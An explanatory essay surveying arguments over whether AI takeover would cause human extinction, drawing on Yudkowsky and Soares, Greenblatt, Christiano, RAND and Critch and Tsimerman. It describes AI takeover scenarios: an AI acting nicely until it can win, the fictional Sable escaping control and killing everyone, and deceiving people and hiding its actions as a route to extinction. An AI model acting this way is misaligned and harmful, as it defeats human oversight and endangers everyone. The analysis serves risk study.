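The book's title makes a stronger claim than its online supplement. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in that supplement, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would expect the warning to mention that. The page calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but doesn't give a number. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review on LessWrong, prefers "everyone (probably) dies".

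### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how companies make AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AIs as "grown, not crafted". Engineers write the program that trains a model, but they don't write the model's behaviour. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers to improve the model's score. The resulting model works, but nobody can tell from the numbers whether training produced the goal its developers wanted or a different one that happened to go along with a good score. Human evolution led to a similar mismatch. Liking sweet food helped our ancestors because it contained energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

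Testing may not reveal whether an AI is nice or only acts nice. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, since it might act that way for many reasons. A much more capable AI would also have options that never came up in training.

According to Adler, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people could solve the problem by trial and error, as they solved flight, if they could survive their mistakes. In an online debate, Yudkowsky compared the situation to raising a dragon. Whatever its owners learn while it is small has to work the first time it is big enough to burn down the city, and slow growth doesn't help much. A critic replied that Yudkowsky needs to identify which difference between the earlier and later situations would make those lessons fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, and someone who expects it to fail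 there has to say why. The critic did accept one worrying difference, that an AI working against its developers might behave well only until it could win. That seems to be the strongest version of Yudkowsky's point, because the good test results and the later disaster would have the same cause.

The next premise is that people would lose a conflict with such an AI. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an article by AISafety.info, argues that a weak AI might obey us and one about as powerful as we are might bargain, but a sufficiently capable one might try to take control. It compares a superintelligence's advantage over humans to our advantage over chimpanzees, which are stronger than we are but would lose a conflict with us even if there were as many of them as of us. We can predict that we would lose without predicting the AI's strategy, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess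 grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

Some of the book's critics think people would have more help than this suggests. If AIs about as good as human researchers exist for several years before a superintelligence does, they could do a lot of safety work in that time. One critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would use the time well. A critical Lawfare review from December 2025 said the book's central thesis "remains unproven".

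The argument's last premise is that an AI that defeated humanity would also kill everyone, though not out of malice. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Similarly, a developer who drains a marsh to build a car park kills the frogs without wishing them harm. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could might overheat the planet, or use up the land and living things that people depend on. It might also kill people to stop them from interfering, for instance by building a second superintelligence with different aims.

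*Resources for Chapter 5* argues that such an AI wouldn't keep people around for their usefulness, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares notes that horses survived being replaced by engines because some people like horses. He says an AI that liked humans in the same way would spare us too, but that nobody knows how to build one.

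### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is a story set in the near future. A company called Galvanic trains an AI model named Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable does much of its reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words, so people can't easily follow it. It has preferences that nobody intended, escapes the company's control, and gathers resources in the outside world. A global pandemic follows in several waves. Sable eventually becomes a superintelligence, and everyone dies. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, outlines the plot chapter by chapter, and AI in Context has published a list of the details it changed for its 40-minute video version.

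Yudkowsky and Soares predict the end point of this story but not the path to it, because they think many different paths lead there. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that the story "isn't a prediction" and that a path soon becomes very unlikely as an author adds details, even if each one is plausible. For example, ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being true.

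*Why did you pick this setup?* describes some of those other paths. AI progress might stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, with people patching its faults along the way, until one day the AIs could push humans aside if they worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares chose an early date mainly because the near future is easier to write about. They also made events especially slow and easy to follow, although they think Galvanic could plausibly have got a superintelligence straight away by telling Sable to improve itself. They made the company fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge.

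A story like this can't be evidence that its ending is likely. The authors agree, and say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. Critics find too little evidence there as well. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book relies on vague theory illustrated by parables, and that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself fiction. In a New York Times review quoted by Semafor, Stephen Marche likened reading the book to spending time with annoying students.

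The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, was more impressed. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that he had put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book for fear that it would give him moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. When another mathematician gave him a copy, he finished it within 24 hours, found it better than he had expected, and used it to organise his thoughts.

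Gowers does not say that the book convinced him, and he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on the risk. But he has become dissatisfied with his old objections. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025 but never released, he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks he offered little more than the first arguments that come to mind, which have well-known answers. He says that anyone who still wants to dismiss the risk needs to respond to those answers.

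Even if people would certainly lose to a superintelligence, the chess comparison doesn't show what the winner would do with them afterwards. Several people who take AI takeover very seriously think the book is wrong on this point.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In September 2025, the month the book came out, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* through Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that about 50% of the people then alive will die "in expectation". The second figure is an average across possible outcomes, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die and half to survive. He calls the topic very speculative and his notes "pretty low-effort".

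For his estimate, Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, when those AIs egregiously defy their developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls them. It doesn't count if the AIs get this power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the deals. So the future that a reader described to the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI systems respect most property and gradually acquire nearly everything, might not be a takeover by his definition.

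His definition of death is broader than usual. It includes changing people without their informed consent in a way that they would consider as bad as death or that turns them into someone extremely different. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, everyone would count as dead even though their bodies were still alive. Scanning someone's brain and running it as software (an "upload") counts as death only if the person did not consent and would not be fine with it on reflection.

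Greenblatt defines extinction as every human in the universe being dead in this sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. People who knowingly choose to die out, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman, don't count. Under the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's definition, fewer than 5,000 survivors is enough for extinction, so it would include a case where an AI kept a thousand people in a shelter and killed everyone else. Greenblatt's definition wouldn't.

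He divides the deaths by cause.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; about 30% of people dead in expectation |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industrial expansion hasn't caused extinction | About 25% of people dead in expectation |

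Industrial expansion is the side effect that Soares describes, and Greenblatt agrees that it would kill everyone if the AIs had all the power and no motive to keep people alive. But he thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive, and an 80% chance that a small motive would be enough. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that people are safe from this cause. He then allows for a 30% chance that the AIs care a good deal more than that, and for the possibility that they don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, and he guesses that in 15 of those 25 points nobody survives.

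Active motives to kill contribute less. Training might leave an AI with peculiar preferences about humans, because humans are so prominent in what it learns from. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably end up with less specific ones.

The number of deaths from the takeover itself is the hardest to estimate. An AI might kill many people to improve its chances of winning or keeping power, or it might kill almost nobody and keep some human allies for a while. Greenblatt thinks a *less* powerful AI is more likely to kill people, because it would find it harder to ensure victory without doing so. This causes some trouble for the book, because the more easily a superintelligence could defeat us, the less reason it has to kill us for being a threat.

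Adding up the chances of extinction gives 15% + 4% + 5% = 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. The sum is slightly too high, since the 5% applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. If we treat the causes as independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%.

For the total deaths, he assumes that about 35% of people die in futures without extinction:

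25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

He doesn't derive the 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. Those figures imply that, in the futures where people avoid extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21%, and active motives perhaps 3%. If these causes also act independently, 64% of people survive all of them and 36% die. With 22% for extinction instead of 25%, the total is still about 50%.

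The arithmetic holds up, but the inputs are guesses. The one that matters most is Greenblatt's 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. A commenter on the notes accepted the general argument but put that chance at only 10% to 15%. Using 12% instead would cut the chance that a small motive saves people from industrial expansion from 68% to about 10%, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

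### Would an AI spare people if it cost almost nothing?

To keep people alive, a superintelligence would have to give up very little of what it stood to gain. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could then use the resources of other galaxies for billions of years, and a billion years is 12 billion months, so he estimates that it would sacrifice well under a billionth of everything it could eventually have. Keeping people only as uploads might mean sacrificing a trillionth.

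Paul Christiano had made the same argument in 2023, in reply to Soares's post. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on many things they barely care about. People pay to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they have no connection with, and to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI might easily care to the same slight degree about the civilisation that created it. The way minds acquire preferences seems messy, as the difficulty of alignment suggests, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all. He could imagine being persuaded that the chance of its caring was as low as 50%, but not 10%.

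Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it matters *how* an AI cares. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose that an AI picks up millions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and sets aside a billionth of the universe to satisfy it. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

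Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions. They argue more generally that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the humans would like the results. In the 2023 exchange, Soares said that if an AI replaced us with an optimised imitation of humanity, he would count that as killing us.

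Christiano answered that people can care about what another creature wants, not just about having that kind of creature around. Someone who cares slightly about cows doesn't replace them with better cow-shaped objects. They care a little about whether the actual cows get what they would like, and try not to do anything the cows would find crazy if they could understand it. An AI with this sort of concern for people wouldn't edit them against their will. The disagreement therefore depends on whether minds commonly pick up respect for others' wishes or whether it is peculiar to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards the second view, because they suspect that picking up preferences from one's surroundings is a human quirk that may be related to peer pressure and our tribal past. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has seen what a superintelligence would prefer.

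An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else does. It might one day meet aliens who would pay to have humans back. Greenblatt also considers "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do the other a favour because they predict the other will do the same. Civilisations elsewhere that want humans to survive could influence an AI this way, if it accepted such reasoning. Soares found some of this plausible. He could imagine the AI storing records of our brains and selling them to aliens, and he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo. But he thought people who ask why an AI would kill us want to know whether it would leave us alone, not whether aliens might buy us afterwards.

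A real but small motive to spare people might also fail to protect them. According to Greenblatt, an impatient AI might not accept a month's delay, several AIs might be competing too fiercely to risk slowing down, or an AI might have so many tiny priorities that it never got around to this one. Humans and their organisations are similarly bad at pursuing goals that take few resources but are nearly irrelevant to everything else they do.

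Christiano thought competition among AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A few days' head start gains almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it could win a war for one of them. He gave a takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, whereas Greenblatt's 50% was the average share of people who would die.

Both sides accept that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it had all the power and did not care about people, either itself or on anyone else's behalf. Soares complained in the exchange that his post was meant to show only this, and that whether the AI would care was a separate question. The claim in the book's title depends both on this point and on the AI not caring.

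### Levin's view: few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt assigns considerable probability to futures in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survives. John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt's estimate, thinks such futures are unlikely and expects superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or everyone.

He doubts that people would stand by while an AI's factories boiled the oceans. They would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks societies resist damage well up to a point and then collapse. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, after which the death rate can rise more than tenfold. Finally, he compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board. Only a small minority kill about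 half the passengers, because that requires a narrow range of speeds and angles.

The comparison with airliners is the weakest of these, and Levin himself calls it loose. Passengers in a plane crash all hit the ground together, but people are spread across every continent, and reaching the last of them is a separate physical problem, which RAND has studied. His argument about resistance is better, but it assumes that people could seriously threaten the AI. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, it could defeat a human uprising without killing everyone who took part.

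Levin gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says that this works out at about 89% of people dead in expectation if AI takes over. He doesn't show the calculation, but we get the same answer if takeovers make up exactly the 29% and the 8%, and the 8% kill half of humanity on average:

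(29% + 8% × 0.5) ÷ 37% ≈ 89%.

This reading assumes that AI doesn't take over in any future with few deaths. If 10 of the 63 points for those futures were takeovers that left nearly everyone alive, the figure would fall from 89% to about 70%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt could come from how likely each thinks such a takeover is, but Levin's three categories don't show his view on that.

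| Who | Assuming that | Extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds superintelligence with current techniques | Overwhelmingly likely | – |
| Levin | AI takes over | About 78%, counting a tiny remnant as extinction (calculated from his figures) | About 89% of people die in expectation |
| Greenblatt | Misaligned AI takes over | About 25% | About 50% of people die in expectation |
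| Christiano, 2023 | AI takes over | No figure | About a 50% chance that billions die |

### Who should care about the difference

Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about these numbers aren't "very action-guiding". He thinks people probably shouldn't act differently if they believe extinction is 10% likely after a takeover rather than 90%. Christiano likewise considered the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. Levin agrees that the gap between his own estimate and Greenblatt's matters little on most worldviews.

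This is right for anyone who thinks mainly about the long-term future. In the earlier example of three futures, losing the rest of the universe to AI was almost as bad as extinction, however well people lived in the solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares share that outlook and say that even if AI left people a millionth or a billionth of the universe, losing the rest would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

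This disagreement matters more to people who care mostly about those alive today. If the chance of a takeover is 20%, the average person's chance of dying from one is 10% on Greenblatt's figures and nearly 20% on Yudkowsky and Soares's. Few people would accept either risk. But someone with a fatal illness might think that superintelligence, if it went well, would raise their chance of survival by 15 percentage points. If they cared only about surviving, the gamble would look worthwhile on Greenblatt's figures but not on Yudkowsky and Soares's.

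The figures also affect which precautions are worth taking. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives even if a takeover eventually succeeded, because earlier failed attempts might kill many people, for example with a pandemic. Better defences against pandemics would then be valuable, but they would only delay deaths if everyone were going to die anyway.

Greenblatt's estimate roughly halves the expected number of lives saved by preventing a takeover, compared with assuming that takeover means extinction. Explaining why he had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. If they reduced the probability of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, the number would be about four million on Greenblatt's estimate.

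The difference between takeover and extinction may matter most to the people who issue the warnings. In the 2023 exchange, one participant argued that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that extinction is nearly certain, if it isn't, would therefore frighten them into supporting a policy for a false reason. The participant compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system, but said that he thought confinement unlikely and meant death literally.

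## RAND's study of whether AI could kill every human

An AI that tried to kill every human might not succeed. In May 2025 RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a report on this, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, studied whether an AI could exterminate humanity, not whether it would try.

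The RAND researchers counted only the death of every human as extinction. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify. They also excluded a disaster with a few thousand survivors, because Vermeer thinks a group that small could eventually rebuild the population.

The team doubted that estimates of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers, so they tried to disprove a hypothesis instead. It held that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". One sound counterexample would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one wouldn't prove it, since the team might have missed something. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that only might kill everyone is not a counterexample.

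### Nuclear war, disease and a hotter planet

The team examined three dangers that people often call existential and found nuclear war the least likely to kill everyone. Vermeer says that if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025), wrote that they "could find no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

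The death toll could still be enormous. *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Another team of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even on the higher estimate, about three billion people would survive.

The RAND team was less sure about engineered disease. Vermeer calls it a plausible extinction threat, but in the report the researchers could not determine whether such a pandemic was a likely cause of extinction, though they "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would need another way to kill them.

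The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people would move, if necessary to the poles. But somebody who deliberately released greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

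Heat that makes the whole planet uninhabitable came closest to meeting RAND's standard, probably because it would affect people everywhere. A bomb or a disease will always fail to reach some people.

For any of these scenarios, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
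- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

An AI that lacked any of the four would fail. It needs the last one because AI now depends on power supplies and data centres that people run, and these would almost certainly shut down before everyone was dead. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The first requirement contradicts Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect everyone to die as a side effect of what an AI does for other reasons. The RAND team thought extinction was implausible by any of the three routes it studied unless someone was trying to cause it. That seems right while people run the world, because they would notice the planet becoming uninhabitable and try to stop it. It is much less convincing after a takeover, when an AI whose only goal was to build more factories could overheat the Earth with nobody able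 to stop it.

### Why the last survivors are the hard part

In a population of 8.2 billion, a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Each additional nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten, so a death rate of 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. The expected number of survivors doesn't fall below one until the death rate reaches about 99.99999999%.

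The last people would also be harder to kill than the first. Survivors of the initial disaster would tend to be people who lived far from others, had some natural resistance, or took precautions early. A method that killed 99% of the population might therefore kill far fewer than 99% of those who remained. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would also have to defeat people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. He cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Even so, the survivors have millions of descendants today.

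An attacker could combine several methods, so that each had to kill only the people the others had missed. The RAND researchers accept that this would make extinction more likely. They add that a small surviving population might later be wiped out by a natural disaster that today's civilisation could survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that catastrophes are more dangerous in combination, but still considers total extinction "a very high bar".

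If a remnant died out centuries later, people could disagree about whether AI had caused the extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between avoiding extinction for a stated period and avoiding it in the long run. They also distinguish extinction from the loss of every population able to reproduce. A dozen elderly survivors could not produce another generation without some remarkable technology, but humanity would not be extinct until the last of them died.

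### "All or almost all"

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses five short stories to show how AI might cause "omnicide", defined as events where "all or almost all humans are killed". Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at Toronto.

Critch and Tsimerman sort these events by who, if anyone, intended to kill. They count an omnicide as intentional even if the killer meant to kill only some people. An example is a government that sets out to destroy an enemy's army and starts a war that kills almost all of humanity. The law similarly treats a shooting as intentional when someone shoots at one person and hits another.

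| Who intends to kill? | What happens in the story | Who dies? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, and farming gives way to infrastructure for machines | Most of the people still left by then |
| States | Automated armies turn border violations into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its own government releases a disease | Most people |
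| Individuals | A small number of people use AI to plan attacks around the world | Most people or everyone |
| AI | AI systems win a war with human allies, keep the survivors content, then use them as raw material | Everyone, it seems |

Only the last story clearly ends in extinction. Critch and Tsimerman introduce the first as one in which all humans are killed, but in its final sentence only "most remaining humans" die. In the third, the company has a vaccine for its own staff, so presumably some of them survive.

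Four of the five stories end before the part that is difficult by RAND's standard, which is killing the last survivors. That is acceptable in a taxonomy meant to help people prevent such events, since hardly anyone would be reassured to learn that a few thousand people might survive. But killing every human requires different things to go wrong than killing almost every human. A war that escalated out of control could kill almost everyone without anyone wanting that result or searching for survivors. Killing everyone seems to require either that somebody keep killing after the war is won or that the whole planet become uninhabitable. RAND's first requirement, an AI that aims at extinction, is therefore reasonable for killing everyone but plainly too strict for killing almost everyone.

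Extinction can also happen without omnicide, since infertility or falling birth rates could end humanity without anyone being killed. Critch and Tsimerman leave these out and focus on killing because it is more abrupt, and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

In *p(doom)* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed considering "p(catastrophe)" as well as p(doom), and suggested counting any incident that kills about 1% of the population or more as a catastrophe. Covid, which by his figure killed about one person in a thousand, would not qualify. Marcus found it hard to think of a realistic extinction scenario, because it would require killing people in "every nook and cranny on earth", but he could easily think of catastrophes. For instance, criminals betting on a fall in share prices might use AI to shut down the American power grid, and the United States might wrongly blame Russia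 and start a war.

The same disaster can therefore be an extinction, an omnicide or merely a catastrophe, depending on who is counting.

| Survivors, out of 8.2 billion people | Marcus: catastrophe? | Critch and Tsimerman: omnicide? | 2022 forecasting tournament: extinction? | RAND: extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 billion (1% die) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3.2 billion (61% die) | Yes | No | No | No |
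| 820,000 (99.99% die) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who relies on RAND's evidence could consistently say that an engineered pandemic is a plausible cause of omnicide but a doubtful cause of extinction. The headline "AI is unlikely to kill us all" would be compatible with both claims, and with the deaths of nearly everyone.

### Extinction as one end point among several

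Counting survivors leaves out what kind of future they have. In their October 2026 analysis of how AI could eliminate humanity, Sienicki and Sienicki treat existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" made up of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. They ask how a failure would begin, how it would spread, why nobody would stop it, and what would make the loss permanent. Evidence for one of these steps isn't evidence for the rest. For example, studies of accidents show that small failures can spread through connected systems, but not that the result could be extinction.

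They set out the total risk roughly as

p(existential) = p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + p(existential without a catastrophe).

Here a catastrophe is an AI-related disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three end points if a catastrophe happens. The last term covers futures that go permanently wrong without a catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of control.

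Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, so suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, that Q is 90%, and that there is a 4% chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. The total is

10% × 10% + 4% = 5%.

RAND's finding that people are hard to exterminate is only limited evidence that Q is high, because 800,000 survivors might never rebuild or might live under an AI they could never remove. The finding doesn't affect the 4%, which is most of the risk in this example.

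In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff made an early attempt to estimate the odds of human extinction and of AI taking control, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He used reference classes, which are groups of past events similar to the one being forecast. For AI more capable than people, he looked at what happened to other animals when humans arrived. About half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging the extinction rate over all eight gives about 6%, and averaging it over some 450 primate species gives about 0.1%. He made similar calculations for invasive species, earlier inventions that had seemed threatening, and defective products.

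Depending on how he combined them, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The chance that AI controls the resources people now have was much higher, at 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%. He thought existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie somewhere between the two ranges.

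The higher figures are mostly shares of resources rather than chances of a takeover. An expected share of 20% could mean a one-in-five chance that AI gets everything, or a certainty that it gets a fifth. One of the comparisons behind the figures is the share of resources that governments and companies hold, which few people would call doom. Freitas-Groff described the exercise as rough and dependent on subjective judgements, and ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that we can learn much about human extinction from other species, because humans are so different from them. The precise numbers deserve little weight, but the general pattern is more believable, because humans have taken land and food from many species that still exist.

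### Threats that nobody has described

The main objection to RAND's method is that a superintelligence need not choose from a list of dangers people already know about. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, complained that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three they studied. It said they had tried to predict what something vastly smarter than themselves would do.

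ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives the objection some support. He thinks it's unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly cause extinction, and that technologies nobody has developed yet may well be the greatest direct risk. Marcus also admitted that his failure to think of a compelling scenario proved little, since people once couldn't imagine heavier-than-air flight. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons also depends on the number that exist today.

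One reader of the Observatory's reply argued that a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so the first step should be to name a concrete strategy that RAND had missed. This is a fair demand, because unless someone specifies the mechanism, nobody can work out how many people it would reach, what might stop it, or whether it is physically possible. Intelligence does not remove every limit. Even a chess grandmaster cannot checkmate a lone king with just a king and a bishop, and RAND was in effect asking whether exterminating humanity is also impossible, however intelligent the attacker.

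Vermeer doesn't rule out extinction, and he is right not to, since unknown technologies could make it possible. He wrote in Scientific American that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. But unknown technologies are a poor reason to call extinction likely, because inventions we can't imagine could just as easily support the hope that a friendly AI would protect us from every danger.

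The disagreement also affects policy. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a lot about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers to reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The Observatory calls this a "wait and see" approach and considers it irresponsible. It points out that the full report treats two of the three ways AI might lead to nuclear weapons being used as serious risks, and discounts them as existential threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

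The Observatory's other criticism, that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later, is stronger because it doesn't depend on any unknown technology. Conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. An AI might gain control with similarly few deaths, or by manipulating people so well that they never resisted. It could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, the survivors of a war live pleasantly for a time and are exterminated only later.

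People who expected to be killed might fight on or hide, unlike the Dutch, who expected to live if they surrendered. But an AI could conceal its intentions, and it would have centuries to find anyone who hid. Distance and isolation protect people much better from a sudden attack than from a patient ruler. Once an AI had that much control, whether anyone survived would depend mainly on what it wanted, the question RAND's team had set aside.

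## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without an attack

AI systems could come to run the world without attacking anyone or even trying to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose their influence through a long series of ordinary decisions, as companies, governments and individuals keep choosing machines over people because the machines are cheaper or better. Humanity could be permanently disempowered even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

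According to the argument, economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they can't neglect them too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this need matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even cruel regimes have relied on human labour, and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

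### The economy, culture and the state

Someone can buy a cup of coffee because they have earned money, and because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn some too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, much of that money will go to whoever owns them, and businesses will have less reason to make what ordinary people want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved on to more complex work, but AI might be able to do that work too.

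Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on having people oversee every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Employers also have a reason to prefer software, because they don't owe it minimum wages or safe working conditions. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so employers find fewer skilled people and need AI more. The early signs may be encouraging, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

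The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative* disempowerment, people may live well on investments or state payments while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that live in human hosts. A harmful ideology can spread widely, but if it ruins the communities that hold it, it tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, an ideology could thrive however much it harmed people. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts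 entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it shows how an idea can spread because AI systems reproduce it easily.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the bureaucracy and fight. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human police, who come from the population they control and may refuse to fire on it. AI police would have no families among the protesters, and AI surveillance might detect a movement before it grew. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need its help just to find out what their rights were.

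### When the state stops needing taxpayers

A "rentier state" is a country that lives on oil revenue or other outside income. Its government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without asking much of its citizens, and people who pay little tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues think AI profits could have a similar effect.

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of them from taxes on its citizens' work. It can spend 10 on schools and health care that make people a fifth more productive, which raises the revenue from those taxes by a fifth. Later, AI companies do most of the work. Total revenue has doubled to 200, but only 10 of it comes from taxes on citizens' work.

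| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Revenue from citizens' work | 80 | 10 |
| Extra revenue from spending 10 on schools and health | 16 | 2 |
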